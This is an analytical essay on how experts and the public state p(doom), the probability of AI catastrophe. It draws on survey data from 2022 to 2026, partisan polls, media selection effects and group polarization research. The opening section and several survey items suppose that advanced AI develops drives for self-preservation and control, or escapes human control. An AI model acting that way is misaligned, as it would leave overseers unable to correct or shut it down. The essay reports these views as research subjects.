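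- **AI as an uncontrollable agent.** People with this view tend to agree that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. They want more caution.

Those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AI off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated it 1.8. These groups look a lot like the two camps, but people's beliefs can go together simply because one follows from another. Someone who thinks a dam is about to burst will probably also think that the engineers should be worried and that the village downstream should move, whether or not he belongs to a movement. Each of Field's clusters is likewise close to being a single argument. If AI is only a tool, for example, then people can turn it off, catastrophe is unlikely, and there is less reason to wait.

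Better evidence of loyalty would be a link between beliefs that have no logical connection, such as a person's p(doom) and their opinion on abortion. The closest test in the survey is the statement that some AIs may deserve moral concern for their own sake, which accelerationists and worriers could each easily accept or reject. According to Field, it had little correlation with the other beliefs, which is weak evidence against loyalty as the explanation. The safety researchers did agree with it more than the rest, with an average of 4.29 against 3.29 for academics. However, all nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

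The totals also don't fit well with a split into two loyal camps. Before the reading exercise described below, 43% of participants agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of participants must have agreed with both. A person can consistently think that the public discussion is exaggerated and that the problem deserves work, though neither camp says both very often.

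#### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Many of the experts didn't know the vocabulary of the safety literature. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

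That may be true of some skeptics, but the survey can't establish it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which means that one answer accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The direction of causation is also unclear, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. A skeptic could also use Field's argument against the most worried participants, who knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others. LeCun argued with Stuart Russell about instrumental convergence in 2019, so his low estimate can't be due to never having heard of it.

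Field also had participants read one of four short passages and then rate the statements again. Three were warnings, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI, for comparison. Opinions barely changed, and Field takes this as a sign of two robust worldviews, adding that people may be defensive. But with 87 participants, each passage had only about 22 readers, too few to detect anything but a large change. The reading also took less than five minutes, and experts should not be expected to change their minds about the end of the world that quickly.

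People who care about AI risk, whether they think it is high or low, were probably also more likely to reply to the survey. Because the nine statements measure agreement rather than probability, the results can't show how accurately a person's p(doom) would predict their cluster. Surveys that asked researchers for numbers are better evidence about that.

### High numbers among the builders

A p(doom) doesn't reliably show which side someone is on, because not all heads of AI companies state low ones. In a 2023 podcast interview, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%, including disasters that people might cause by misusing AI. His company has continued to build some of the most capable models in the world. The programmer Armin Ronacher, who looked up Amodei's estimate on Wikipedia in September 2026, describes it in *P(doom)*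 (Ronacher, 2026) as the probability of "something bad happening".

His employees show the same combination. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software blogger paddo (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of extinction this decade at over 10%, and that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. You couldn't tell from Coxon's and Amodei's p(doom)s which of them had resigned. But they may well disagree about a very important fact, whether a careful company makes disaster less likely by staying in the race,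 so paddo goes a bit far in concluding that the disagreement "was never about the facts".

A high probability of catastrophe doesn't necessarily rule out being an accelerationist either. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, which is critical of e/acc, describes the movement's core belief as the view that AI's possible benefits far outweigh its risks. Someone who put the probability of catastrophe at 15% could still hold that view if the benefits seemed large enough.

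At the other end, Ronacher doesn't think AI will cause extinction, and thinks humanity would have little to worry about even if nobody slowed down. An accelerationist might expect him to be an ally, but his views on policy make it hard to say which camp he is in, and his p(doom) doesn't help. He complains of "total regulatory failure" in Europe and the United States, and would have liked regulators to make companies that train on public data help others learn from their models in return. He also opposes Amodei's proposal to slow the most advanced AI, because he thinks it would leave a few American companies in charge, and he is glad that Chinese laboratories release models anyone can download.

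He isn't unusual. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 25% of American adults were not very concerned, or not concerned at all, that future AI might threaten human survival. But 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, so at least 11% held both views. They may want standards because they worry about lost jobs or misuse. More people in the poll worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm by themselves (33%).

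Someone may also want caution because of a low estimate, since 1% of eight billion people is still 80 million. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner who decides for all of humanity whether to accept some risk of extinction in exchange for much faster economic growth from AI that outperforms people at every job. In their model, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and might prefer not to build the AI at all if the risk could not be brought to zero.

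Growiec and Prettner found one assumption that reverses the second result. If extra wealth keeps adding to people's well-being without limit, the planner may accept the gamble, because the rich future becomes valuable enough to make up for the chance of having no future. Even then, the planner would spend heavily on safety. So two people who both put the probability of catastrophe at 2% could disagree about whether to build advanced AI because one of them thinks there is a limit to how much wealth can improve well-being.

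### The alarm and the backlash of September 2026

Politicians had taken an interest in AI risk before, but in September 2026 the White House and its opponents began to argue about it. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that posts by Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, reached more than 100 million people overnight. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself, and denied that fears about this were a "marketing stunt". Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, agreed with him the next day and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

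Within days Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing down. Musk and Altman endorsed the idea, so the heads of three rival companies were now asking for something that e/acc supporters would have called "decel" in 2023. Critics still make Andreessen's bootlegger argument against such companies.

The reaction was also much quicker than in 2023. Johnston collected over 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that AI safety belongs to the "woke left". All nine rose sharply right after Coxon's resignation. Johnston blames insiders and political groups, including the firm Andreessen Horowitz, the campaign groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the White House.

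Johnston is a campaigner on the other side, and his evidence is weaker than his conclusion. He chose accounts because they were attacking AI safety, so their hostility to it shows little. The sharp rise could reflect coordination, or people reacting independently to the biggest AI story of the year, as Coxon's supporters did. He does acknowledge that some of the busiest accounts had no known connection to the industry, and that a few belonged to people on the left who think AI danger is hype. His evidence about who funds the campaign groups seems stronger. *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an AFP guide published by eNCA, also reports that Andreessen and his allies give large sums to political committees, which support both Republicans and Democrats who favour AI growth. Anthropic is leading an effort to match them. Donors who give to both parties presumably hope to keep AI from becoming a party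 issue, or at least to keep either party from opposing them.

In mid-September, President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". On 16 September, an account linked to the Department of War posted a picture of him with the caption that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country", according to *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), an opinion piece in a London student newspaper. Johnston reports that the White House shared a similar post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". By contrasting Americanism with effective altruism, a charitable movement, the posts made a person's position on AI risk a test of patriotism.

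Trump had softened his position by early November, when he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. But he hadn't changed sides. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Either he had revised his estimate of the danger since calling it a hoax in September, or the hoax post was not an estimate. The post reads more like expressive reporting than a forecast, but outsiders can't be sure.

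Journalists struggled to fit everyone into the old categories. AFP put Amodei among the "doomers", LeCun with the accelerationists, and OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in a "cautious middle". Eleven days later, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, described a range of competing voices rather than two sides. These included two well-known Trump allies, David Sacks and Steve Bannon. Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, is firmly against regulation, while Bannon signed a call in 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

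### Do Democrats and Republicans disagree about the risk?

Supporters of the two parties do differ on AI, but less than the politicians' posts might suggest. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that about half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Four polls from September 2026 give more detail, and three of them have figures by party or by vote.

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a Politico poll that asked over 2,000 adults directly about the destruction of humanity. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Trump and AI* (2026) is an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from an unnamed pollster, so it deserves less weight. The Quinnipiac poll gives no comparable figures by party.

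| Poll | Answer | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI* | Puts safety before innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Landymore | At least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Landymore | Wants to pause development | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Labow | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| *Trump and AI* | Disapproves of Trump's handling of AI policy | 86% | 18% | 68 |

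Democrats and Republicans differ modestly about the danger itself, and a majority of each sees at least a moderate chance of disaster. But in a Politico poll, the 17% of Americans who were "almost certain" AI could wipe out humanity were evenly split between Harris's voters and Trump's. If a high estimate were a sign of being a Democrat, this group should have shown the clearest partisan gap.

The parties differ more about what to do, though comparisons between separate polls are rough. Even within Politico's poll, the difference between a 10-point gap and a 14-point gap could easily be chance. The AP-NORC survey provides clearer evidence because the same people answered both kinds of question. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, but they were 22 points apart on whether AI was developing too fast. Rivalry with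 China may explain part of this. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that many Americans, especially Trump's voters, want to stay ahead of other countries even though they see serious risks. A Republican who sees a moderate chance of catastrophe and wants to win the race is in much the same position as Amodei, who also wants to keep a lead over China.

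A respondent who chooses "moderate" may have in mind anything from 5% to 50%. These polls also came within three weeks of Coxon's resignation, when the news was full of warnings and the president had just called them a hoax. Voters often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust, so the gap could grow. In late September, though, the politicians had not persuaded many people. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported from the same AP-NORC survey that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But only 23% trusted the Democrats more than the Republicans to deal with it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

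## Did stated estimates move toward the extremes?

If people had started stating p(doom)s mainly to show which side they were on, their numbers should have moved towards 0% and 100% as the camps hardened. The answers could have spread further from the average, more of them could have been close to 0% or 100%, or they could have gathered around two separate values with few in between. Any of these changes can happen without the others. For example, if people who all used to say 5% now give answers from 5% to 45%, the spread has grown, but nobody has moved closer to 0% or come near 100%.

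### Percentage points and log-odds

The result also depends on the scale. A skeptic who starts at 1% can move down by at most one percentage point, but if she goes to 0.01%, she thinks catastrophe is about a hundred times less likely than before. Log-odds show this change better. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of its odds, p/(1−p). In base 10, 50% has log-odds of 0, 1% has about −2, and 0.01% has about −4. A difference of 1 means that the odds differ by a factor of ten.

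Imagine two pairs of people who each state an estimate before 2023 and again afterwards:

| | Before | After | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The skeptic hardens | 1% and 30% | 0.01% and 30% | 29, then 30 | 1.6, then 3.6 |
| Both become more worried | 0.1% and 10% | 5% and 40% | 9.9, then 35 | 2.0, then 1.1 |

In percentage points, the gap between the hardened skeptic's estimate and her partner's barely changes, while the gap between the two people who both grew more worried widens. In log-odds, the first gap widens a lot and the second narrows.

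The better scale depends on the purpose. Someone deciding how much to spend on safety should use percentage points, since cutting the risk from 30% to 20% saves far more lives on average than cutting it from 1% to 0.01%. Someone who wants to know how firmly people hold their views should use log-odds, which show how much evidence it would take to change their minds. To return to 1%, a skeptic at 0.01% would need to see evidence about a hundred times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Log-odds don't work at 0% or 100%. The log-odds of 0% are minus infinity, so one founder who answers "zero" makes the average of any group minus infinity.

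### What researchers answered in 2022 and 2023

The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers several times with nearly identical questions. The answers are anonymous, so respondents can't use them to win favor with either camp. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the survey of summer 2022, which had 738 respondents and ended almost four months before ChatGPT came out, with the survey of October 2023, which had 2,778.

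The researchers randomly assigned each respondent one of several versions of a question about extinction. Respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question | Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | Median | 5% | 5% |
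| | Mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| | Standard deviation | 22.1 points | 23 points |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | Median | 10% | 10% |
| | Mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| | Standard deviation | 26.2 points | 26 points |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad" | Median | 5% | 5% |
| | Mean | 14% | 9% |
| | Share giving it at least 10% | 48% | 38% |

The spread of answers to the extinction questions barely changed. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, rose by less than a point on one version and fell slightly on the other. The middle half of the answers covered the same range in both years, which was 19 points wide for the broader version and 29 points wide for the version about control.

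The surveys could have missed a small change, because only 149 people answered the broader version in 2022, compared with 1,321 in 2023. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers, which gives 22.1/√149, or 1.8 points, for 2022 and 0.6 points for 2023. The margin of error for the difference between the two years is therefore about 3.8 points, so the true change was probably between a fall of 3.3 points and a rise of 4.3.

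The wording of the question affected estimates more than the year did. In both years, the median estimate for extinction caused by losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI in general, even though a specific kind of AI extinction can't be more likely than AI extinction of any kind. Perhaps a disaster seems more plausible when people are told how it would happen.

Answers to the question about long-run effects did change. The share of researchers who gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 10% fell by ten percentage points, which is too much to be chance, while the median stayed the same. The fall came during the same months that Hinton left Google and hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement. It isn't clear why the extinction questions don't show the same fall, though their 2022 samples were so small that a fall of about three points could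 have gone undetected.

In 2022, researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In 2023, that date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. Researchers came to expect very capable AI much sooner, but they did not think it more likely to end in disaster. These views are consistent because the question about disaster had no time limit, so the answer doesn't depend on when the AI arrives.

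The answers don't form two peaks either, at least in percentage points. In 2023, about 42% of researchers gave "extremely bad" outcomes less than a 5% chance, 20% gave them between 5% and 10%, 28% gave them between 10% and 25%, and the last 10% went higher. Any cluster of researchers who thought catastrophe nearly certain must fall within that last 10%. Optimists and pessimists also had much in common. About 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

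In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) also report how far respondents thought people's concerns about AI came from misunderstanding the research, a question that might have revealed hardening camps. In 2022, 59% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", and 55% did in 2023. This dismissive view was already common before e/acc was widely known, and it had not grown by October 2023.

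#### Where the surveys could miss a change

These figures are all in percentage points, which make changes near zero hard to see. If a quarter of the researchers had gone from 1% to zero, the mean would have fallen by only a quarter of a point. In 2023, 36% of researchers gave exactly zero to extremely good outcomes, extremely bad ones or both. AI Impacts offers the anonymous answers for download on the page for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Someone with the equivalent data for 2022 could count the zeros in both years and check whether skeptics had become more extreme.

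The respondents were not the same people in both years. AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six publication venues in 2023. The wider pool probably made little difference, because in 2023 researchers from the two original conferences answered much like everyone else. But comparing two groups can't show how any one person's view changed. The overall results could look the same if as many researchers grew more alarmed as grew less alarmed.

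Only 15% of the researchers who received an invitation to the 2023 survey took part. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome. In a discussion of the survey paper, Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the rest, the true share would be only about 20%.

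*FAQ* (Grace, 2025) gives several reasons to think the bias is much smaller. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end of the survey. Respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" also gave a median estimate of 5%, and fear of extinction is unlikely to have been their reason for taking part. The bias would distort the comparison between 2022 and 2023 only if it changed between those years. It may have, since the subject was in the news by 2023, but the medians would then have stayed stable only if a real change in opinion had offset the change in bias.

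The survey's timing is a bigger problem. AI Impacts collected the 2023 answers between 11 and 24 October. Andreessen published his manifesto during that period, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman three and a half weeks after it ended, and The New York Times devoted a column to p(doom) in December. The survey is therefore a good test of how the alarm affected researchers' estimates, but it ran too early to be a good test of how the camps affected them.

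### How far apart people already were

A forecasting tournament held before ChatGPT provides a baseline. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events in the near future. They estimated, among many other things, the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The journal paper by Grace and colleagues lists the medians:

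| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

Both the AI experts and the superforecasters thought extinction unlikely, and their estimates were only 2.6 percentage points apart, but the AI experts' odds were about eight times as high. If some estimates from 2026 are 0.4% and others are several per cent, that would not show that the quarrels of 2023 caused the gap, because the same gap appeared in the 2022 tournament, which began when e/acc was only weeks old.

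Social circles may have contributed to the gap even then. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People could have chosen friends who shared their outlook, or adopted their friends' outlook, long before the 2023 split.

Some differences between small probability estimates may not reflect differences of opinion. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment by the economist Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Seeing examples of the odds of other rare events lowered their answers by a factor of almost a million. A wide spread in log-odds may therefore partly reflect how hard people find it to tell one in a hundred from one in a million. Professional researchers are more used to numbers, but they also rarely have to choose between 1% and 0.001%.

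### After October 2023

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, which would be the natural way to see how the split affected estimates, but as of October 2025 Grace was still describing the results as "coming soon". According to Alexander, more than half of the researchers in that survey gave a probability of 10% or higher. The share in 2023 was 41% to 51%, depending on the wording of the question, so it may have risen by a few points or hardly at all. Alexander's figure also can't show whether answers moved towards the extremes, because 10% and 99% both count as "at least 10%".

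The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts questions to the same people every month. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel began in June 2025 and includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It started too late to measure the 2023 split, but it can show whether groups are still moving apart.

Stated estimates don't seem to have moved toward the extremes so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeats a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will affect society by 2040. The question doesn't measure expectations of catastrophe, since a large effect could be wonderful or terrible. But in response to a year of progress, both experts and superforecasters predicted a larger effect than before, even though the superforecasters had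 been the more skeptical group in 2022.

In the panel's first waves, experts also disagreed widely on a question in which no camp has a stake. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. The panel's organisers also compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Experts' forecasts of AI progress therefore seem to depend little on which of these groups they belong to.

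In May and June 2026 the panel finally turned to catastrophe, which its organisers defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI would cause this by three dates, in a world where AI progresses slowly until 2030 and in one where it progresses rapidly:

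| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 2022 tournament had asked about a catastrophe on the same scale. Its AI experts gave a median of 12% by 2100, and its superforecasters 2.13%. An expert's overall estimate should fall between their figures for slow and rapid AI progress, so the typical 2026 expert's estimate was probably below 12%. This is weak evidence that experts have become less worried, because the new panel includes many economists and policy specialists and the old group did not. But it is hard to reconcile with a general move towards 100%.

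Superforecasters in the same survey were more pessimistic than experts about less extreme AI disasters. Their median probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Treating superforecasters as simply the optimistic side is therefore misleading, because they expect plenty of harm from AI but doubt that a serious accident would lead to the end of humanity.

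Forecasters outside the panel also give low figures. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026, users of the prediction platform Metaculus gave a mean probability of 5% to extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100. AI accounted for about three of those five percentage points.

Some recent headlines that seem to show a big rise are about different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, in three rounds in late 2025. The University of Queensland (2026) announced that, if nobody acts to reduce the risks over the next five years, the experts think 18 of the 24 are more than 10% likely to be catastrophic. Here "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. Humanity has recovered from disasters far worse than a million deaths, so this 10%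 and the 5% of 2023 measure different things.

Researchers' views on what to do about AI may have changed more than their views on how dangerous it is. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The surveys asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain. Researchers could easily have become more supportive of a slowdown without raising their p(doom)s, since they now expect dangerous systems sooner and the heads of several AI companies were asking for a slowdown by autumn 2026.

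### Did well-known people move?

The public hears far more from a few famous people than from thousands of anonymous researchers. Before 2023, most of these famous people mainly described the danger in words rather than numbers, so their earlier and later views can't be compared cleanly.

| Person | Before 2023 | Since the start of 2023 | What changed besides the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away | 10–20% or 50%, depending on the list (2025) | From a date to a probability |
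| Yoshua Bengio | Thought human-level AI was probably decades away | 20% (2025 list) | From a date to a probability |
| Yann LeCun | Takeover would need "many stupid engineering mistakes" (2016) | Below 1% (2023); below 0.01% (2025 list); "zero concerns" (2026) | From words to a number and back |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Wrote that humanity would not solve the problem of aligning AI (April 2022) | Above 95% (2025 list) | From words to a number |
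| Paul Christiano | Founded a research centre to work on aligning AI (2021) | 46% (April 2023); "meaningful risk" (September 2026) | The event and the time span |
| Dario Amodei | Coauthored a paper on accidents in AI systems (2016) | 10–25% (2023) | The number includes misuse by people |
| Elon Musk | Called AI "our biggest existential threat" (2014) | 10–30% (2025 list) | From words to a number |
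| Dan Hendrycks | About 20% (2021, as he recalled in 2023) | Above 80% (2023) | Possibly nothing |

Most of the 2025 figures come from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which compiles other people's lists, so the figures may be older than the paper. Yudkowsky has warned about AI since the early 2000s and coauthored *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible.

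Yudkowsky and LeCun have been at opposite ends of the table since before the camps formed. LeCun seems to have gone from below 1% to below 0.01%, which would be at least a hundredfold drop if he started at 1%, but he may not have moved at all, since a belief of 0.001% fits both statements. Hinton and Bengio did change their minds, but they moved from little concern to somewhere between 10% and 50%, which isn't close to either extreme. Hendrycks, the only one with a number from both periods, moved a long way towards 100%. He did so between 2021 and 2023, so most or all of the change probably came before the accelerationists had much of a following.

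Christiano's estimates show how easily a change in definition can be mistaken for a change of opinion. In April 2023 he put the probability that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%, and the probability that most people would die in that period at about 20%. Either could appear on a list as his p(doom). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He clearly thinks the danger is closer than he used to, but it is impossible to tell whether he thinks it is greater overall, because he gave no number and was talking about a much shorter period.

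The lists also differ on Hinton. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, from August 2025, lists him at 10–20%, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, from September 2025, lists him at 50%. Hinton has said that he personally judges the risk to be above 50%, but lowers his estimate to 10–20% after allowing for the opinions of people who disagree with him. The difference between the lists therefore doesn't show that his estimate more than doubled in a month.

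### How quotation makes views look extreme

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from 11 people. Five are above 25%, and the median is about 20%. In the AI Impacts survey, only one researcher in ten gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 25% or more, and the median was 5%. The questions differ slightly, and researchers gave somewhat higher answers when asked directly about extinction, but a large gap remained. The people on the list were chosen because someone thought their opinions worth repeating, so their estimates may not be representative.

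Suppose 100 people have an opinion about AI catastrophe, and 20 of them hold extreme views, close to 0% or to 100%. A journalist looking for a lively quotation calls the extreme ones more often. Over a year, half of the 20 get into the news, along with one in twenty of the other 80:

- extreme views quoted: 20 × 1/2 = 10
- moderate views quoted: 80 × 1/20 = 4

A reader sees 14 opinions, and 10 of them, or 71%, are extreme. Only 20% of the people are.

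This selective quotation can look like a trend. Suppose that a few years earlier, when hardly anyone cared about the subject, journalists quoted one in twenty of the 100 people, whatever their views. Readers would have seen one extreme view and four moderate ones. Between the two periods, the extreme share of published opinion would have risen from 20% to 71%, and the number of extreme quotations from one to ten, even though none of the 100 people had changed their minds.

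A reader who knew how strongly the news favoured extreme views could correct for it. In this example, journalists quote an extreme person ten times as often as a moderate one, and the odds that a quoted view is extreme are 10 to 4. Dividing the first number by ten gives odds of 1 to 4, which matches the true share of 20%. In practice nobody knows the ratio, and it surely differs between newspapers, podcasts and social media. The quoting rates used here, one half and one in twenty, are invented.

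Selection also happens outside journalism. People with a strong opinion are more likely to post it, and other users are more likely to share it. Organisers also select participants, sometimes on purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that recruited people because they disagreed, with one group at 20% and the other at 0.12%. At a public event at Harvard, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median audience member arrived with an estimate of 40–60%, presumably because people who aren't worried about extinction seldom attend such events.

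News value can make an ordinary number look extreme. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his estimate in September 2026, CBS News ran the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Nearly half of the researchers in the 2023 survey had already given extinction or permanent disempowerment at least 10%, though many readers must have taken the headline as a sign that AI researchers had become far more worried. The survey respondents had answered anonymously, before most people had heard of p(doom), whereas Hubinger was a named employee of a leading AI company speaking in public. His claim was also stronger than theirs, since he was talking about everyone dying and, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), about the next decade.

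## What happens to estimates when people argue within and across camps?

People who talk mainly to those who agree with them tend to come away with a stronger version of the view they already shared, an effect psychologists call group polarization. Unlike selective quotation, which can make opinion look more extreme without changing anyone's mind, group polarization changes what people believe. It happens within a single group, but two groups that start on opposite sides and each polarize will end up further apart. If this happened to the concerned and the accelerationists in 2023, their estimates could have moved apart even though everyone was sincere.

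### Why like-minded groups move

In a 1969 experiment, the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had French students discuss President de Gaulle, whom they tended to like, and Americans, whom they tended to dislike. Brauer et al. (1995) recount that after the discussions the students liked de Gaulle more and Americans less. If the students had only been conforming, they would have moved toward their group's average without changing it.

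*The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) describes an earlier experiment by James Stoner, then a master's student at MIT. Stoner gave male management students twelve problems about risk, which they answered first alone and then as a group. In one, a man with a secure job for life could join a new company, and the students had to say how likely the company must be to stay financially sound before he should move. Twelve of the thirteen groups accepted more risk than their typical member had at first. When the students gave their private opinions afterwards, 39% had moved towards risk, 16% had moved towards caution, and 45% had not changed. Later researchers found that groups became more cautious on other problems, such as whether to marry. Groups generally moved further in the direction they already leaned, and those that leaned strongly moved most.

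Sunstein suggested that these results help explain party-line votes, feuds and extremism on the internet. He cited a possible example among federal judges in Washington. Panels that seemed likely to be hostile to a government agency upheld its reading of the law 62% of the time when presidents of both parties had appointed their members, but 33% of the time when presidents of one party had appointed them all. Sunstein offered this only as a reasonable speculation.

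Psychologists disagree about why discussion makes like-minded groups more extreme. According to persuasive arguments theory, people shift because they hear arguments for their side that they didn't already know. Another explanation, social comparison theory, is that people want to look good to the group and to themselves. Someone who thinks he is bolder than average finds that the others are just as bold, so he becomes bolder to stay ahead. Learning other people's positions without hearing their arguments produces about half as large a shift as discussion does. That fits social comparison, though people may also be treating the positions as evidence.

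According to self-categorization theory, people move towards their idea of a typical member of their group. The presence of a rival group increases polarization, perhaps because members then picture the typical member as someone very unlike the rivals. An accelerationist who hears constant jokes about doomers may come to feel that a proper accelerationist puts the probability of catastrophe at zero. In an experiment that Sunstein describes, psychology students discussed subjects such as nuclear power and affirmative action. They polarized most when they sat alone at computers in separate rooms and the researchers had stressed that they were taking part as group members. Pseudonymous Twitter users with "e/acc" in their display names are in much the same position.

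The evidence doesn't clearly favour one theory of group polarization. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* (1988) covers eleven experiments, some of them on estimating probabilities, and reports somewhat more support for persuasive arguments than for social comparison. The psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur made a stronger claim in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, that arguments are a sufficient explanation. They were answering G. Sanders and R. S. Baron, who thought that arguments mostly help people move in a direction that social comparison already makes attractive. Brauer et al. propose a simpler cause, that repeating an opinion makes it more extreme. If they are right, people who give their p(doom) on one podcast after another may be pushing their own estimates higher or lower.

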